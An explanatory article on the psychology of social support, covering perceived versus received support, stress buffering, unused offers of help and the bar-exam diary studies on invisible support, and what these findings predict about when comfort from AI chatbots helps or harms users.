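# What the Psychology of Social Support Predicts About When AI Comfort Helps or Harms

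## What social support means and the puzzle in its effects

Social support is the comfort, advice and practical help that people get from one another. People who believe they could get it if they needed it tend to cope better with stress. But people who report having received it often cope no better than people who report none, and sometimes feel worse.

Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler (2000) described this puzzle when introducing a diary study of couples. Many studies had linked the availability of support to better mental health under stress, but the much smaller body of research on actual help had not found a benefit. In *Dysfunctional Social Support*, Semmer, Kälin and colleagues (2025) described a similar pattern in workplaces, where the support that backfires is typically support someone has received. The puzzle is also relevant to AI comfort, meaning the emotional support that an AI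 system gives in conversation. Explaining how requires a few definitions and one equation.

### Kinds of support

Cohen and Wills (1985), in *Stress, Social Support, and the Buffering Hypothesis*, sorted support into four kinds by what it does for the person. Informational support is help in understanding and coping with a problem, mostly advice. Practical support, which they called instrumental, is money, goods and services, such as a loan, a lift to the hospital or an evening of childcare. Esteem support is showing someone that they have worth and that others accept them, faults included. Companionship is spending leisure time with others.

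Cohen and Wills treated "emotional support" as another name for esteem support. Later researchers often separate the two, which is useful when thinking about AI. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, defined emotional support as understanding and care, and esteem support as validation and recognition of the person's strengths. When someone fails an exam, a friend who understands how miserable their day has been gives emotional support, and a friend who points out that they have passed harder exams gives esteem support. Telling them the date of the resit is informational support, and lending them notes is practical support.

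A chatbot can offer the first three of these in words. Practical support is harder for it, though it can help a little, for example by drafting a difficult letter. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people to describe a personal situation and rate how much each type of support would matter to them, either from someone close or from an AI. Those rating support from someone close valued emotional support 0.77 standard deviations more than those rating support from an AI, and esteem support 0.64 more. The two groups' ratings of informational support did not detectably differ. So people seem to approach an AI mainly for advice, and they probably receive much of its comfort alongside advice they asked for.

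### Support that people count on and support that they get

A person may expect any of these types of support to be available or may have already received it. Perceived availability is the belief that support would be there if needed. A common measure is Carnegie Mellon University's *Interpersonal Support Evaluation List (ISEL)*, on which people rate statements such as "When I feel lonely, there are several people I can talk to" from "definitely false" to "definitely true".

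Received support consists of specific helpful or comforting acts that have happened. Researchers usually measure it with a checklist such as the Inventory of Socially Supportive Behaviors, on which people mark how often others did each listed thing for them, typically over the past month. One example item, given in *Dependent, but not Perfectionistic, Dysfunctional Attitudes Predict Worsened Mood and Appraisals* (Felix and Hooker, 2016), is "Listened to you talk about your private feelings". Someone who has not phoned a friend in a year can still truthfully agree with the ISEL statement, and someone whose partner listens every evening may feel that nobody would be there in a real crisis.

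Received and perceived support are less closely related than one might expect if, as one long-dominant view holds, people believe they have support because they have a history of getting it. Haber, Cohen and colleagues (2007), in *The relationship between self-reported received and perceived social support*, tested this view by pooling 24 correlations from 23 sources. The average was r = .32, or .35 after a correction for measurement error. They estimated that the two measures share only 10 to 15 percent of their variance. Correlations in single studies ranged from .01 to .64 and depended partly on the questionnaire, averaging .45 in studies that used the ISEL and .28 in those that used a scale of satisfaction with support.

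These numbers are limited because every study in the pool used the same inventory of received support. In each study, the same person also filled in both questionnaires, which Haber and colleagues thought had probably raised the correlation. Poor memory for help does not seem to explain the weak link. Haber and colleagues cite a study in which providers and recipients agreed closely (r = .75) on which supportive acts had occurred. People seem to know fairly well what others have done for them, but they do not base their sense of being supported on it very much.

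The two also differ in how well they predict wellbeing. *Social support and psychological adjustment* (Zell and Stockus, 2025) combined 60 meta-analyses covering more than 2,700 studies and 2.1 million participants. Social support overall correlated with psychological adjustment at r = .24, and the correlation was stronger for perceived support than for received support. The evidence for this difference is better than it was in 2007, when Haber and colleagues noted that the two earlier meta-analyses on the question had found no advantage for perceived support.

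This evidence is still correlational. The overall figure fell to .17 in the six meta-analyses that controlled for other variables, and it was larger in studies that measured everything at one time. Low mood may make friends seem less available, and people in worse trouble may attract more help, so some of the contrast could come from differences in who feels supported and who receives help. The diary studies of couples, discussed in later sections, were partly an attempt to get around this problem.

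### Stress buffering

Support could help in two ways. It might make everyone feel somewhat better, whatever is going on in their lives, which Cohen and Wills called the main-effect model. Or it might work mostly as protection, weakening the link between a stressor and distress. This second possibility is stress buffering, and researchers test for it with a regression:

distress = a + b(stress) + c(support) + d(stress × support)

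Here *a* is the distress of a person with no stress and no support, *b* is the rise in distress for each unit of stress when support is zero, and *c* is the change in distress for each unit of support when stress is zero. The last term represents buffering. Each unit of stress raises distress by *b* + *d*(support), so if *d* is negative, this increase gets smaller as support goes up.

The table uses invented numbers, with support ranging from 0 to 3, stress from 0 to 5, a = 10 and b = 4. It compares pure buffering (c = 0, d = −1) with a pure main effect (c = −2, d = 0).

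| Person | Distress under buffering | Distress under a main effect |
|---|---|---|
| No stress, no support | 10 | 10 |
| No stress, high support | 10 | 4 |
| High stress, no support | 30 | 30 |
| High stress, high support | 15 | 24 |

Under buffering, support halves the distress of a person with a lot of stress but doesn't help a person with none. Each unit of stress adds 4 points of distress for someone without support and only 1 point for someone with the most support. Under a main effect, support lowers distress by 6 points regardless of stress. Cohen and Wills would class the buffering case as partial buffering, because stress still does some harm to the well-supported person. Full buffering, where stress would not raise that person's distress at all, would need a *d* of about −1.33.

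The example also shows how easily a study can miss the difference. In the buffering column, people without support average 20 and those with support 12.5. A researcher who left out the product term would report a general benefit of 7.5 points, although the unstressed half of the sample gained nothing. Cohen and Wills warned of this artefact. A researcher can just as easily make the opposite mistake and find no effect from a strong buffer when hardly anyone in the sample is under stress.

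Cohen and Wills reviewed studies published through 1983 and concluded that buffering appears when researchers measure the perceived availability of resources that fit the needs a stressor creates. Measures of how well a person fits into a large social network showed main effects instead. Three decades later, Felix and Hooker called the evidence for buffering weak.

Part of this disagreement may be statistical. The product term overlaps with the other two terms in the variation in distress it explains, so detecting it takes large samples and reliable questionnaires, which many of the early studies lacked. Checklists of stressful events also include divorce and bereavement, which remove support while adding stress, and this overlap can create the appearance of buffering where there is none. Buffering by perceived availability is a reasonable working assumption, but the size of the effect is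 much less certain than its direction.

### How many people turn to AI for comfort

People look for comfort from three kinds of AI. General assistants such as ChatGPT answer all kinds of questions, companion apps such as Character.AI offer a persona to talk to, and wellbeing apps use psychotherapy techniques in conversation. General assistants are the most widely used. In Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey of Americans who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, 83 percent of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8 percent had used Character.AI.

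The best estimate is probably that one in ten American adults ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, the share who said so in a February 2026 poll reported in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Only 4 percent said they use them for companionship, compared with 42 percent who use them to search for information. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the share using them for emotional support at 20 percent among people aged 18 to 29 and 2 percent among those 65 and over. Silberling's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026), citing another Pew study, reports a figure of 12 percent among American teenagers.

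Elon University's headline figure is much higher, 27 percent of adult internet users, because its definition includes people who chat with an AI for amusement. Of that group, 32 percent had discussed their feelings with an AI and a fifth had turned to one when lonely. Those shares are roughly 9 and 5 percent of adult internet users, close to Pew's results.

However, when OpenAI's researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations, they found that 1.9 percent of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. They had a language model sort messages into 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context. OpenAI summarised the study in *How people are using ChatGPT*, and Deming explained the 1.9 percent figure on his blog, forklightning. He contrasted it with a widely read article that had named therapy and companionship as the top use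 of generative AI, based on posts in online forums.

Studies with other samples also find small shares. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2 percent of the conversations collected from active ChatGPT users, a fifth of whom had never used AI for social purposes. *People use AI for companionship much less than we're led to think* (Iyer, 2025) reported that 2.9 percent of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude were for emotional support or personal advice. A year later, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) put personal guidance at about 6 percent of conversations. The newer category includes questions about careers and money, so the higher figure is not evidence that the share doubled. Relationships made up 12 percent of the personal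 guidance conversations, or less than 1 percent of all conversations.

The surveys and the message counts are compatible. Someone who uses ChatGPT all year for recipes and spreadsheet formulas, and turns to it for comfort on one bad night, is included in Pew's 10 percent but barely affects the 1.9 percent. Automatic sorting by topic may also miss distress that someone expresses through a question about sleep or a difficult boss.

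United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts the daily volume at more than 2.5 billion messages, so the 1.9 percent share implies about 48 million messages a day on relationships and personal reflection. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time of that study. By July 2026, OpenAI was reporting more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

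### Why the distinction matters for AI

Friends sleep, have troubles of their own and get tired of hearing about the same problem, but a chatbot is available even at four in the morning. One respondent in Elon University's survey wrote that with AI "there's always somebody there that wants to talk", which reads almost like an item on the ISEL. If the findings on perceived availability also apply to chatbots, that belief should help people under stress, perhaps even on days when they never open the app.

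But a chatbot can also deliver more received support than any friend could sustain, and the user will almost certainly notice it, having typed out the problem and read the reply. Among human couples, support that the recipient notices is the kind linked to poor outcomes. Still, 65 percent of Elon University's respondents often or sometimes felt comforted after using AI. But feeling comforted at the end of a conversation doesn't necessarily mean being less distressed the next day, which is when the diary studies of couples found harmful effects.

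Both halves of the puzzle may apply to AI, but this is a prediction, and the evidence for it so far comes from people helping people. If it holds, the word "support" in the regression would cover two variables with opposite effects on distress. In the worked example, a highly stressed person who fully trusts that help is available scores 15 instead of 30. If each long, comforting conversation added 2 points of distress by the next day, three conversations would bring the score to 21, and eight would cancel the benefit. Comparing users of the chatbot with non-users would show only the net result. An experiment that told participants to chat every day would mostly test received support and reveal little about the value of knowing that the chatbot is there.

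## Why believing that help is available reduces stress

Cohen and Wills thought support could act at two points between a bad event and the distress that follows. They defined stress as what arises when a person judges a situation to be threatening or demanding and has no suitable response to it. Someone who is confident of getting help may never judge the situation that way. If they do, support can still limit the harm by solving the problem, making it seem less important or calming the body's reaction.

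Solving a problem usually requires someone to do something, but believing that someone would help may be enough to change how a person judges the problem. A woman waiting for a biopsy result might see a bad outcome as less harmful because she would not face it alone. Or she might feel better able to cope with it because she expects to have help, even if she never needs it.

### Separating the belief from the help

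In data from a large national survey, Wethington and Kessler (1986) found that perceived support, the belief that help is available, generally predicted adjustment to stressful events better than received support did. This suggests that the belief itself changes how people judge their situation, and is not just a sign that they get help. Wethington and Kessler also found signs that received support works through perceived support. A friend's visit, for example, may help partly by convincing someone that the friend would come again. The researchers treated their results as provisional because the survey measured everything at one time.

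Kessler, Kendler and Heath (1994) looked for the mechanism behind buffering in a sample of female twins. As buffering implies, acute stress had a weaker link with major depression among women who felt well supported. The researchers found no evidence that the link was weaker because these women received more help, coped in better ways, or carried genes that made them both resilient and inclined to feel supported.

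This result counts against the view that the belief is only a sign of actual help. It also fits poorly with the safety-net idea, because people who tackle problems more confidently should presumably cope differently. The remaining explanation is that the belief makes the situation look less threatening. However, this is an argument by elimination, and coping questionnaires may miss much of what people do.

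The kind of help a person counts on also matters. Cohen and Wills expected advice and esteem support to help with many kinds of trouble, because feeling helpless and losing self-esteem are part of stress. They expected practical help and companionship to matter mainly when the person lacks those things. Chatbots offer mostly advice and esteem support. If the theory carries over to them, knowing that one is available should help someone facing an exam or a row with their manager, but do much less for someone who can't pay the rent.

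### Offers of help that nobody took up

An experimenter can separate the effect of believing help is available from the effect of receiving it by offering help that nobody uses. Surveys cannot fully separate the two, since people who expect help usually get some.

Sarason, Sarason and Lindner (1983), in *Assessed and Experimentally Provided Social Support*, gave 80 psychology students 15 minutes to solve 13 difficult anagrams. To add pressure, the experimenter told them that the task drew on an important part of intelligence and that most college students should be able to finish it. The experimenter also told some students that he or she would be next door and that they could come in for any reason. None of them did, but they solved an average of 5.33 anagrams, compared with 3.78 for students who were not offered help. Most of the gain came from students who had reported having few people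 to turn to. In that group, the offer also reduced scores on a questionnaire about distracting thoughts from 25.10 to 20.20.

In a companion experiment, Sarason and colleagues asked 113 students to fill in the middle of stories about people with everyday problems, and rated how much initiative the main character took. One group heard that many people feel uneasy about the task and that the experimenter would be there to answer questions. Students dissatisfied with the support in their lives wrote the most resourceful characters after hearing this, while satisfied students did best with plain instructions.

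A third group in this experiment heard that the task bothers few people and that the experimenter would answer no more questions. Surprisingly, this also seemed to help the dissatisfied students, who scored 10.64 for initiative, compared with 8.70 under plain instructions. Sarason and colleagues suggested that hearing that most people manage had reassured these students. Some of the benefit in these experiments may therefore have come from reassurance rather than from the availability of help.

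Results for the body's response to stress are less clear. In a 1997 experiment, 49 people gave a speech, and blood pressure rose less among those who knew they could get help. O'Donovan and Hughes raised two objections to this experiment in *Access to Social Support in Life and in the Laboratory* (2008). The comparison group had heard nothing about help, so the offer may have calmed one group or its absence may have worried the other. The experimenter had also thanked participants and said "I'd like to be helpful if you should need any help", which made the help look like a return for a favour. Sarason and colleagues had used the same sentence in the anagram experiment, so the second objection applies there too.

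O'Donovan and Hughes therefore compared three conditions. They recruited 74 women who had scored in the top or bottom third on a questionnaire about how many people they could count on. Each woman read magazine articles aloud to a camera for six minutes, believing the experimenter would grade her. The experimenter offered help to some women, told others she would not help them, and did not mention help to the rest. The offer had no overall effect on blood pressure or heart rate, but its effect on heart rate depended on how much support the women had in their lives.

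The table compares this result with those of Sarason and colleagues. "Low support" means having few people to count on, except in the story experiment, where it means dissatisfaction with the support available. "No offer" means an outright refusal in the heart-rate row and no mention of help in the other two.

| Outcome | Low support, offer | Low support, no offer | High support, offer | High support, no offer |
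|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagrams solved | 5.50 | 2.95 | 5.15 | 4.61 |
| Initiative in stories | 12.80 | 8.70 | 9.78 | 11.63 |
| Rise in heart rate (beats per minute) | 2.01 | 6.12 | 6.85 | 1.52 |

In all three rows, people with little support did better with the offer, while those with plenty of support gained little from it or did worse. *Social support and performance in a golf-putting experiment* (2010) similarly found that support provided in the experiment mainly improved the putting of novice golfers who were low in perceived support.

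The heart-rate result is the weakest of these. Each cell of the design had only about a dozen women, and the two key comparisons had p-values of .04 and .05. A faster heart rate also doesn't clearly mean more distress. Teoh and Hilmert, in *Social support as a comfort or an encouragement*, found inconsistent results across studies of support and cardiovascular reactivity, and proposed that support can have two contrasting effects. If an offer of help encourages one person to try harder and comforts another, the first may well have the faster pulse.

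These experiments make it plausible that an offer of help can reduce stress even when it goes unused, at least for people who feel they lack support. If the same is true of AI, knowing that a chatbot is available should most help people with few others to turn to. This prediction may not hold, because the helper in the experiments was a person nearby who had just made an explicit offer, whereas a chatbot is available without having made one, and someone under stress may not think of it.

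### Comfort without telling anyone

People can also draw comfort from their relationships without mentioning a problem, for example by thinking about close friends or family or spending time with them. Taylor, Welch and colleagues called this implicit support in *Cultural Differences in the Impact of Social Support*. It differs slightly from perceived availability because it does not depend on believing that one could ask for help.

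They tested it with 81 students, about half Asian or Asian American and half European American. All of them gave a speech and counted backwards from 2,083 by 13s while the experimenter urged them to go faster. Beforehand, some wrote about a group they were close to, some wrote a letter asking someone close for advice and support, and a control group wrote about campus landmarks.

Among the Asian and Asian American students, those who wrote the letter became more distressed than those who wrote about their group, with average changes of 0.63 and −0.28 on a standardised scale. The letter writers' levels of the stress hormone cortisol also rose more than the control group's. Among the European Americans, distress did not differ significantly between the conditions, but cortisol rose more in students who wrote about their group than in the control group.

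Taylor and colleagues concluded that each culture benefits more from a different form of support, but the comparison with the control group suggests something narrower. In both cultures, writing about a valued group reduced stress no more than writing about campus landmarks. The clearest finding is that asking for help increased stress among the Asian and Asian American students, even though they received no reply and therefore no help.

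*Culture and Social Support* (Kim, Sherman and Taylor, 2008) reviews research on why Asian Americans seek less support than European Americans. Asian Americans were more likely to say that others would help without being asked, that people should solve their own problems, and that asking could damage relationships. Only the worry about relationships accounted for the difference in how much support they sought. In one experiment, one member of each couple prepared a speech while the other worked on a puzzle. Asian Americans asked their partners for more help when the puzzle was easy than when it was hard, while European Americans asked equally often in both cases.

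A chatbot has no work of its own for a request to interrupt, so people who avoid asking friends for help because they don't want to burden them might find it easier to believe that a chatbot's help is available, and to use it. But even an AI that is always available probably can't provide the comfort of belonging to a family or group.

### Where the belief comes from

Whether an AI can create a similar belief depends partly on how people come to believe that others would help them. Memories of being helped are probably not the main source, since received and perceived support are only weakly related, as the previous section described. The National Cancer Institute's *Social Support* describes another explanation, from research on how people judge one another. When people decide how supportive someone is, they rarely search their memory for evidence and seem to rely instead on a general impression,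 which could have several sources.

The belief that help is available may come from childhood. In John Bowlby's attachment theory, a child with dependable parents comes to expect help from others and carries this expectation into adult life. O'Donovan and Hughes note that measures of perceived support behave like measures of a stable personal characteristic, which fits this account. Some evidence on social skills also fits. Sarason and colleagues describe a study in which observers watched videotaped conversations and rated people low in support as less likeable and less effective. However, this could also mean that such people are right to think they have less help available.

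Early experience probably influences whether people believe help is available, but doesn't fully determine it. If upbringing and personality mostly determined this belief, a chatbot's constant availability should make little difference. People would trust it about as much as they trust others, so those who need it most would gain the least. But in the experiments on unused help, a single offer from a stranger helped mainly students with little support.

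Lakey and Orehek proposed a different account, relational regulation theory, in 2011 to explain why people who feel supported have better mental health even when they are not under stress. According to *Relational regulation theory* (Lakey, 2014), people keep their thoughts and feelings steady more through ordinary conversation and shared activities than through conversations about coping with stress. Who has this effect on someone depends largely on that person's taste. Someone may feel supported by a brother with whom they mostly discuss football, but not by a kinder, wiser colleague.

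*The role of ordinary conversation and shared activity in the main effect* tested this in three studies. In two of them, 193 and 149 students rated three important people in their lives and their own reactions to each. In the third, 72 strangers took turns sharing an activity with one another. How people felt depended strongly on whom they were with or thinking about.

The theory may extend to companions who are not present. In *Symbolic Providers Help People Regulate Affect Relationally*, Lakey, Cooper and colleagues (2014) asked people to rate figures they knew only through media. They found the same links between perceived support and mood as for real people, and watching these figures helped participants recover after their mood worsened. A chatbot might plausibly do at least as well, since it can reply and a television character cannot.

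Relational regulation theory predicts that a person's sense that a chatbot is there for them comes more from months of talking about recipes, films and work than from how it responds in a crisis. This sense should also vary a great deal between users of the same system. The benefit should be a main effect, the *c* in the earlier regression, so it would appear on days with little stress as well as stressful ones. It might also be brief, since *Differential effects of received social support and mental health symptomology on affect* linked received support with better mood more clearly in the moment than over longer periods.

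The belief may also come from help that people did not notice or did not think of as help. A man whose wife quietly takes over the school run during his busiest month may never list it as support, but still feel that he can rely on her. This would help explain the weak link between received and perceived support. A chatbot has fewer opportunities to help unnoticed, because its user sees every reply. The nearest equivalent may be help with an ordinary task, such as answering a question about a spreadsheet late at night, which the user might not regard as support. If unnoticed help is the main source of the belief, comforting conversations would do little to build it.

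### What users report about constant availability

People who use AI for comfort mention that it is always there. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 adults who used general assistants or similar products for emotional support at least once a week. For two weeks, participants filled in a diary after these conversations, producing 92 entries, and then gave interviews. All 24 gave convenience as a reason for using AI. Many valued being able to reach it at any time, including when no person was available, and one wrote that "it's there whenever I'm in trouble".

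Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, found something similar in Reddit discussions. They list constant availability among the qualities that attract people to AI for support, along with anonymity, a lack of judgement and no burden on the listener.

These reports make it plausible that some users hold a belief much like perceived availability, but they don't establish that it protects anyone. Volpato and colleagues recruited frequent users, so they probably missed people who had stopped using AI because it disappointed them. They also excluded people taking medication for their mental health. Huang and colleagues caution that people who post on Reddit may not represent other users. Neither study separated the effect of knowing the AI was available from the effect of talking to it, so the idea that AI availability buffers stress remains a prediction.

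### When availability stops being believable

An AI service that is meant to be always available may still go down, or a usage limit may end a conversation. A message limit is especially likely to interrupt a long conversation on a bad night, when the user is counting on the AI most. An update can also change how a familiar chatbot talks, and a company can retire the model. Huang and colleagues note that earlier researchers raised concerns about relationships with systems that may change or disappear.

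Explanations of why this belief reduces stress differ on how much losing a familiar AI model should matter. If people mainly want to know they can get help when they need it, a replacement that gives equally good advice should preserve most of the protection. Relational regulation theory implies that it may not, because the old model's manner was part of what suited the user. Even a more capable model could then leave some people feeling less supported. The loss might also confirm the expectations of someone who already expects others to let them down, and make the next system harder for them to trust.

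A sudden change to a popular model could help researchers distinguish these possibilities. They would need to ask users, both before and after the change, how much support they believed was available and how stressed they were. Complaints posted online afterwards would show that some people were upset, but not whether they had become more vulnerable to other stress.

Not knowing whether help is available may itself be stressful. In O'Donovan and Hughes's experiment, the women who had heard nothing about help were the most anxious after the task, averaging 36.91 on the anxiety scale. Women who were offered help averaged 31.35, and those who were refused it averaged 32.16. Knowing whether they could get help may have mattered more to them than having it, although the change in anxiety from before to after the task did not differ significantly between the groups. If something similar holds for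 AI, a chatbot with a limit that users know about in advance could be less stressful to rely on than one that usually answers but sometimes stops without warning.

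## Why support that a person notices can increase distress

In the experiments on unused offers, people knew that help was nearby but never received any. Most people under stress do receive some help, though they don't always notice it. A diary study of couples published in 2000 suggested that comfort works best when the person receiving it is unaware of it. Later laboratory experiments supported part of this finding. Attempts to repeat the diary result have had mixed success, and a larger study by the same researchers failed to reproduce it.

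### The bar examination diaries

Bolger and colleagues recruited 68 couples in which one partner was preparing for the New York State bar examination, which law graduates must pass before they can practise. The exam suits research on stress because graduates know the date well in advance and many need to pass to get steady work.

Each day, examinees recorded their mood and whether their partner had given them emotional support. The partners separately recorded whether they had given any. The analysis covered 32 days.

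Partners reported many acts of support that the examinees did not. A woman who sees that her husband is tense might keep the conversation at dinner on their holiday plans, and record this as emotional support. He might remember only a pleasant dinner. Bolger and colleagues counted support as invisible on days when only the partner's diary mentioned it.

They then looked at how the examinee's distress had changed by the next day. For the most stressful period, just before the exam, the results for depressed mood fit this equation:

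change in depressed mood = 0.07 − 0.16(partner reports giving) + 0.11(examinee reports receiving)

Each bracket equals 1 if the diary answer was yes and 0 if it was no. Depressed mood therefore rose by 0.07 after a day on which neither partner reported support. The table gives the change for all four combinations.

| | Examinee reports no support | Examinee reports support |
|---|---|---|
| Partner reports no support | +0.07 | +0.18 |
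| Partner reports giving support | −0.09 | +0.02 |

Depressed mood fell only after days when the partner gave support and the examinee did not report it. In the equation, depressed mood rose by 0.02 after days when both partners reported support, compared with 0.07 after days without any. Support that the examinee noticed was therefore still better than none, but noticing it removed about two thirds of the benefit.

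The largest rise followed days when the examinee reported receiving support but the partner did not report giving it. Those days are hard to interpret because the partner may have forgotten what they did, or the examinee may have counted a remark that the partner did not think of as support.

Noticing support was linked to greater anxiety, while the partner's report of giving it made no detectable difference. Comfort that both partners recognised was therefore linked to more anxiety than no comfort.

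Shrout, Herman and Bolger (2006), in *The costs and benefits of practical and emotional support on adjustment*, returned to the same 68 couples and added practical support and three more moods. Emotional support that examinees noticed also preceded more anger. Unnoticed emotional support had no detectable benefit for anger, fatigue or vigour, so its advantage was narrower than the first analysis suggested. Practical support showed no significant harm, and examinees were less tired and more vigorous after days on which their partners reported giving it. These examinees seem to have found practical help, such as having someone else do the shopping, easier to accept than comfort.

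One weakness of the method is that it counts support as invisible whenever the partner's diary records it and the examinee's does not. The examinee may have forgotten the support, or the partner may have described ordinary affection as support. If some of these cases were just pleasant evenings, the examinee might have felt better the next day without any hidden help.

### Do distressed people simply get more support?

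Support could be correlated with distress only because people tend to comfort someone who looks miserable. The diary analysis partly guards against this reverse causation by looking at changes in mood from one day to the next, which in effect compares days on which the examinee started out equally distressed.

Seidman, Shrout and Bolger (2006) tested whether this protection was good enough by simulating diaries in which distress brought about support, then analysing them as if they were real. *The Effects of Daily Support Transactions During Acute Stress* (Shrout, Bolger and colleagues, 2009) reports that the analysis did not falsely show support increasing distress.

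A second simulation was less reassuring. When a third factor, such as an important event, caused both the distress and the support, support could appear to increase distress even though it didn't. Seidman and colleagues thought this was an implausible explanation for effects as large as those in the real diaries.

An example with invented numbers shows how comfort that has no effect could appear to increase distress. Suppose examinees fail a practice test on a quarter of days, and each failure raises the next day's depressed mood by 0.4 points beyond what could be predicted from that evening's diary. Their partners offer noticeable comfort on 80 percent of days with a failure and 40 percent of other days. A failed test then precedes 40 percent of evenings with comfort but only 10 percent of evenings without it. Comfort will therefore appear to raise depressed mood by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 points,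 about the size of the real coefficient.

These assumptions are demanding, because the failed test has to cause most of its distress overnight. Also, if hidden bad events explained the whole pattern, partners would be responding to those same events, so their reports of giving support should usually predict more distress too, but in the first study's diaries they predicted less.

Shrout, Herman and Bolger adjusted for two likely third factors, the approaching exam and weekends. Support and distress both increase as the exam approaches, while weekends bring more support and less distress. The pattern stayed essentially the same after these adjustments. The researchers could not adjust for how bad each day had been. A later analysis of new diaries included the number of stressors the examinee reported each day but not their severity, so a failed practice test would count the same as a parking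 fine.

### Advice before a speech

Randomly assigning who gets support can rule out both of these explanations. Bolger and Amarel (2007) did this in three experiments with 257 women. They told each participant that she would have to give an impromptu speech that others would evaluate. Another student, who was secretly working for the researchers, then helped some participants.

In the visible version of the practical help, this student told the participant that a good talk should probably start with a summary and finish with a strong conclusion. In the invisible version, the student asked the experimenter whether it was best to start with a summary and finish strongly. Participants heard the same advice in both versions, but in the invisible one it did not seem to be meant for them. One of the three experiments used reassuring remarks instead of advice, again made either directly or indirectly.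 A comparison group received no support.

Participants who received invisible support reported the least distress. Visible support either made no difference or left participants more distressed than those who received no support. Because the type of support was randomly assigned, these results cannot be explained by more nervous participants attracting more visible help.

The third experiment tested whether the harm came from implying that the recipient cannot cope alone. Visible support that implied the participant needed help raised distress by 1.09 points on a 10-point scale, compared with no support. Visible support without that implication produced neither harm nor benefit.

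So the message of inefficacy can explain why visible help hurt, but not why help without that message did no good. Bolger and Amarel tested one possible explanation, that participants compared themselves with a student who seemed to know more about giving speeches, and found no evidence for it.

Participants nevertheless rated the visible helpers about twice as supportive as the invisible ones, 5.2 against 2.6. Anyone who chose a helper by these ratings would have picked the one who did more harm. The ratings were still reasonable in one way, because the visible helper had tried to help, while the invisible helper appeared to have asked a question for her own benefit.

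The experiments show that noticeable help can cause distress, but they covered only a narrow situation. The helper was a stranger of about the same age who gave unrequested advice minutes before an evaluation. Advice from a spouse of ten years may carry a different message. It may also matter that the participant had no say in whether she got help. In the anagram experiment by Sarason and colleagues, students solved more anagrams when the experimenter openly offered help but left it to them to ask.

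### What noticing help might do to a person

The best-supported explanation is that noticing support can make people feel that others doubt their ability to cope. An examinee whose partner keeps saying "you'll get through this" may start to wonder why the partner thinks it needs saying. Help can also make a person feel less in control. If the partner draws up a new revision timetable, the examinee may feel pushed aside even if neither of them doubts that the examinee will pass.

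Fear of being judged differs from a message of inefficacy because it concerns what people believe the helper now thinks of them, rather than what they think of themselves. Someone can be confident of passing an exam and still regret that their partner saw them crying over a practice paper. The speech experiments provide little evidence on this fear. Bolger and Amarel tested comparison with the helper by asking whether participants felt less able than her, which is different from worrying about her opinion.

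Help also draws attention to the problem. A partner who asks over dinner how the examinee feels about Tuesday's exam reminds them of it on an evening when they might have forgotten it. This could happen even when the partner is kind and the examinee is confident. It would also explain why unnoticed support does better, since much of that support may consist of changing the subject. Maisel and Gable (2009) mention this possibility alongside lower self-esteem and unskilled help, but it can't be tested with the diaries because they did not record what the couples talked about.

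Some of the distress may come from feeling indebted. *Examining the Role of Emotional Support Equity in Marital Relationships* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research in which receiving emotional support increased negative mood, but less so when both spouses supported each other. Similarly, Shrout and colleagues found that on days when examinees both gave and received emotional support, receiving it went with an additional reduction of 0.08 points in anger and 0.12 in fatigue that evening, on scales from 0 to 4. Giving support may have eased the feeling of indebtedness. But people find it easier to support a partner on days when they are coping well, so the better mood may have come first. Of the possible causes, indebtedness seems the most likely to depend on the helper being a person and not an AI.

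Finally, the help may just be bad. Gable and Gosnell (2012) point out that supporting a distressed person effectively can be difficult, and that trying carries risks for the recipient and the relationship. A partner may give advice to someone who wanted sympathy, or cheer up someone who wanted to be taken seriously. This complicates the idea that noticing support increases distress, because people probably notice clumsy help more than skilful help. Researchers using a diary study could then attribute harm to visibility when clumsiness caused it. In Maisel and Gable's diary study of 67 couples, visible and invisible support were both associated with less sadness and anxiety only when the support was responsive, meaning that it showed understanding and care.

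These causes should work at different speeds, so timing gives researchers a way to tell them apart. Shrout and colleagues reason that an awkward exchange, or support that implies a person isn't capable, should change that person's mood within minutes or even seconds. Feeling indebted might take hours or days to develop. In the speech experiments, the harm appeared almost immediately, which fits the idea that the support made participants feel less capable. They also had little reason to feel lasting debt to a stranger.

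Shrout and colleagues concluded from the later bar exam diaries that the effects of daily support are mostly transient. After accounting for support on the same day, they tested 20 possible effects of the previous day's support and found only one that was significant, about as many as chance would produce. This weakens the idea that each comforting conversation leaves some distress that builds up over time.

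### Unnoticed support in conversation

Diaries contain only what each partner chose to report, and the speech experiments involved strangers reading from a script. Howland and Simpson (2010) filmed 85 couples to see what invisible support looks like in real conversations between partners. The participants were 26 on average, and each couple had been together for at least a year. One partner, chosen at random, spent seven minutes discussing something they wanted to change about themselves, such as managing their time better or exercising more. Nobody told the other partner to be supportive.

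Eight trained observers watched every recording and rated how much visible and invisible support the partner gave. They counted support as visible if it was direct, kept the roles of helper and helped distinct, and focused on the person's limitations or on how upsetting the problem was. Invisible support was more like ordinary conversation between equals. The partner might use themselves or a third person as an example, which took attention away from the problem. If someone wanted to manage their time better, a partner could give visible support by telling them to make a list every morning, or invisible support by mentioning that a colleague had started doing so.

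Invisible practical support predicted changes in mood only in combination with how much support recipients thought they had received. Anger and anxiety fell most, and recipients' sense of being capable rose most, when observers saw a lot of invisible practical support but recipients reported relatively little support. Visible support showed no such pattern.

The results were less consistent for emotional support. Anger followed the same pattern, but anxiety did so only among men. Anxiety also fell in some recipients who felt they had received a lot of emotional support, even though observers had seen little invisible support.

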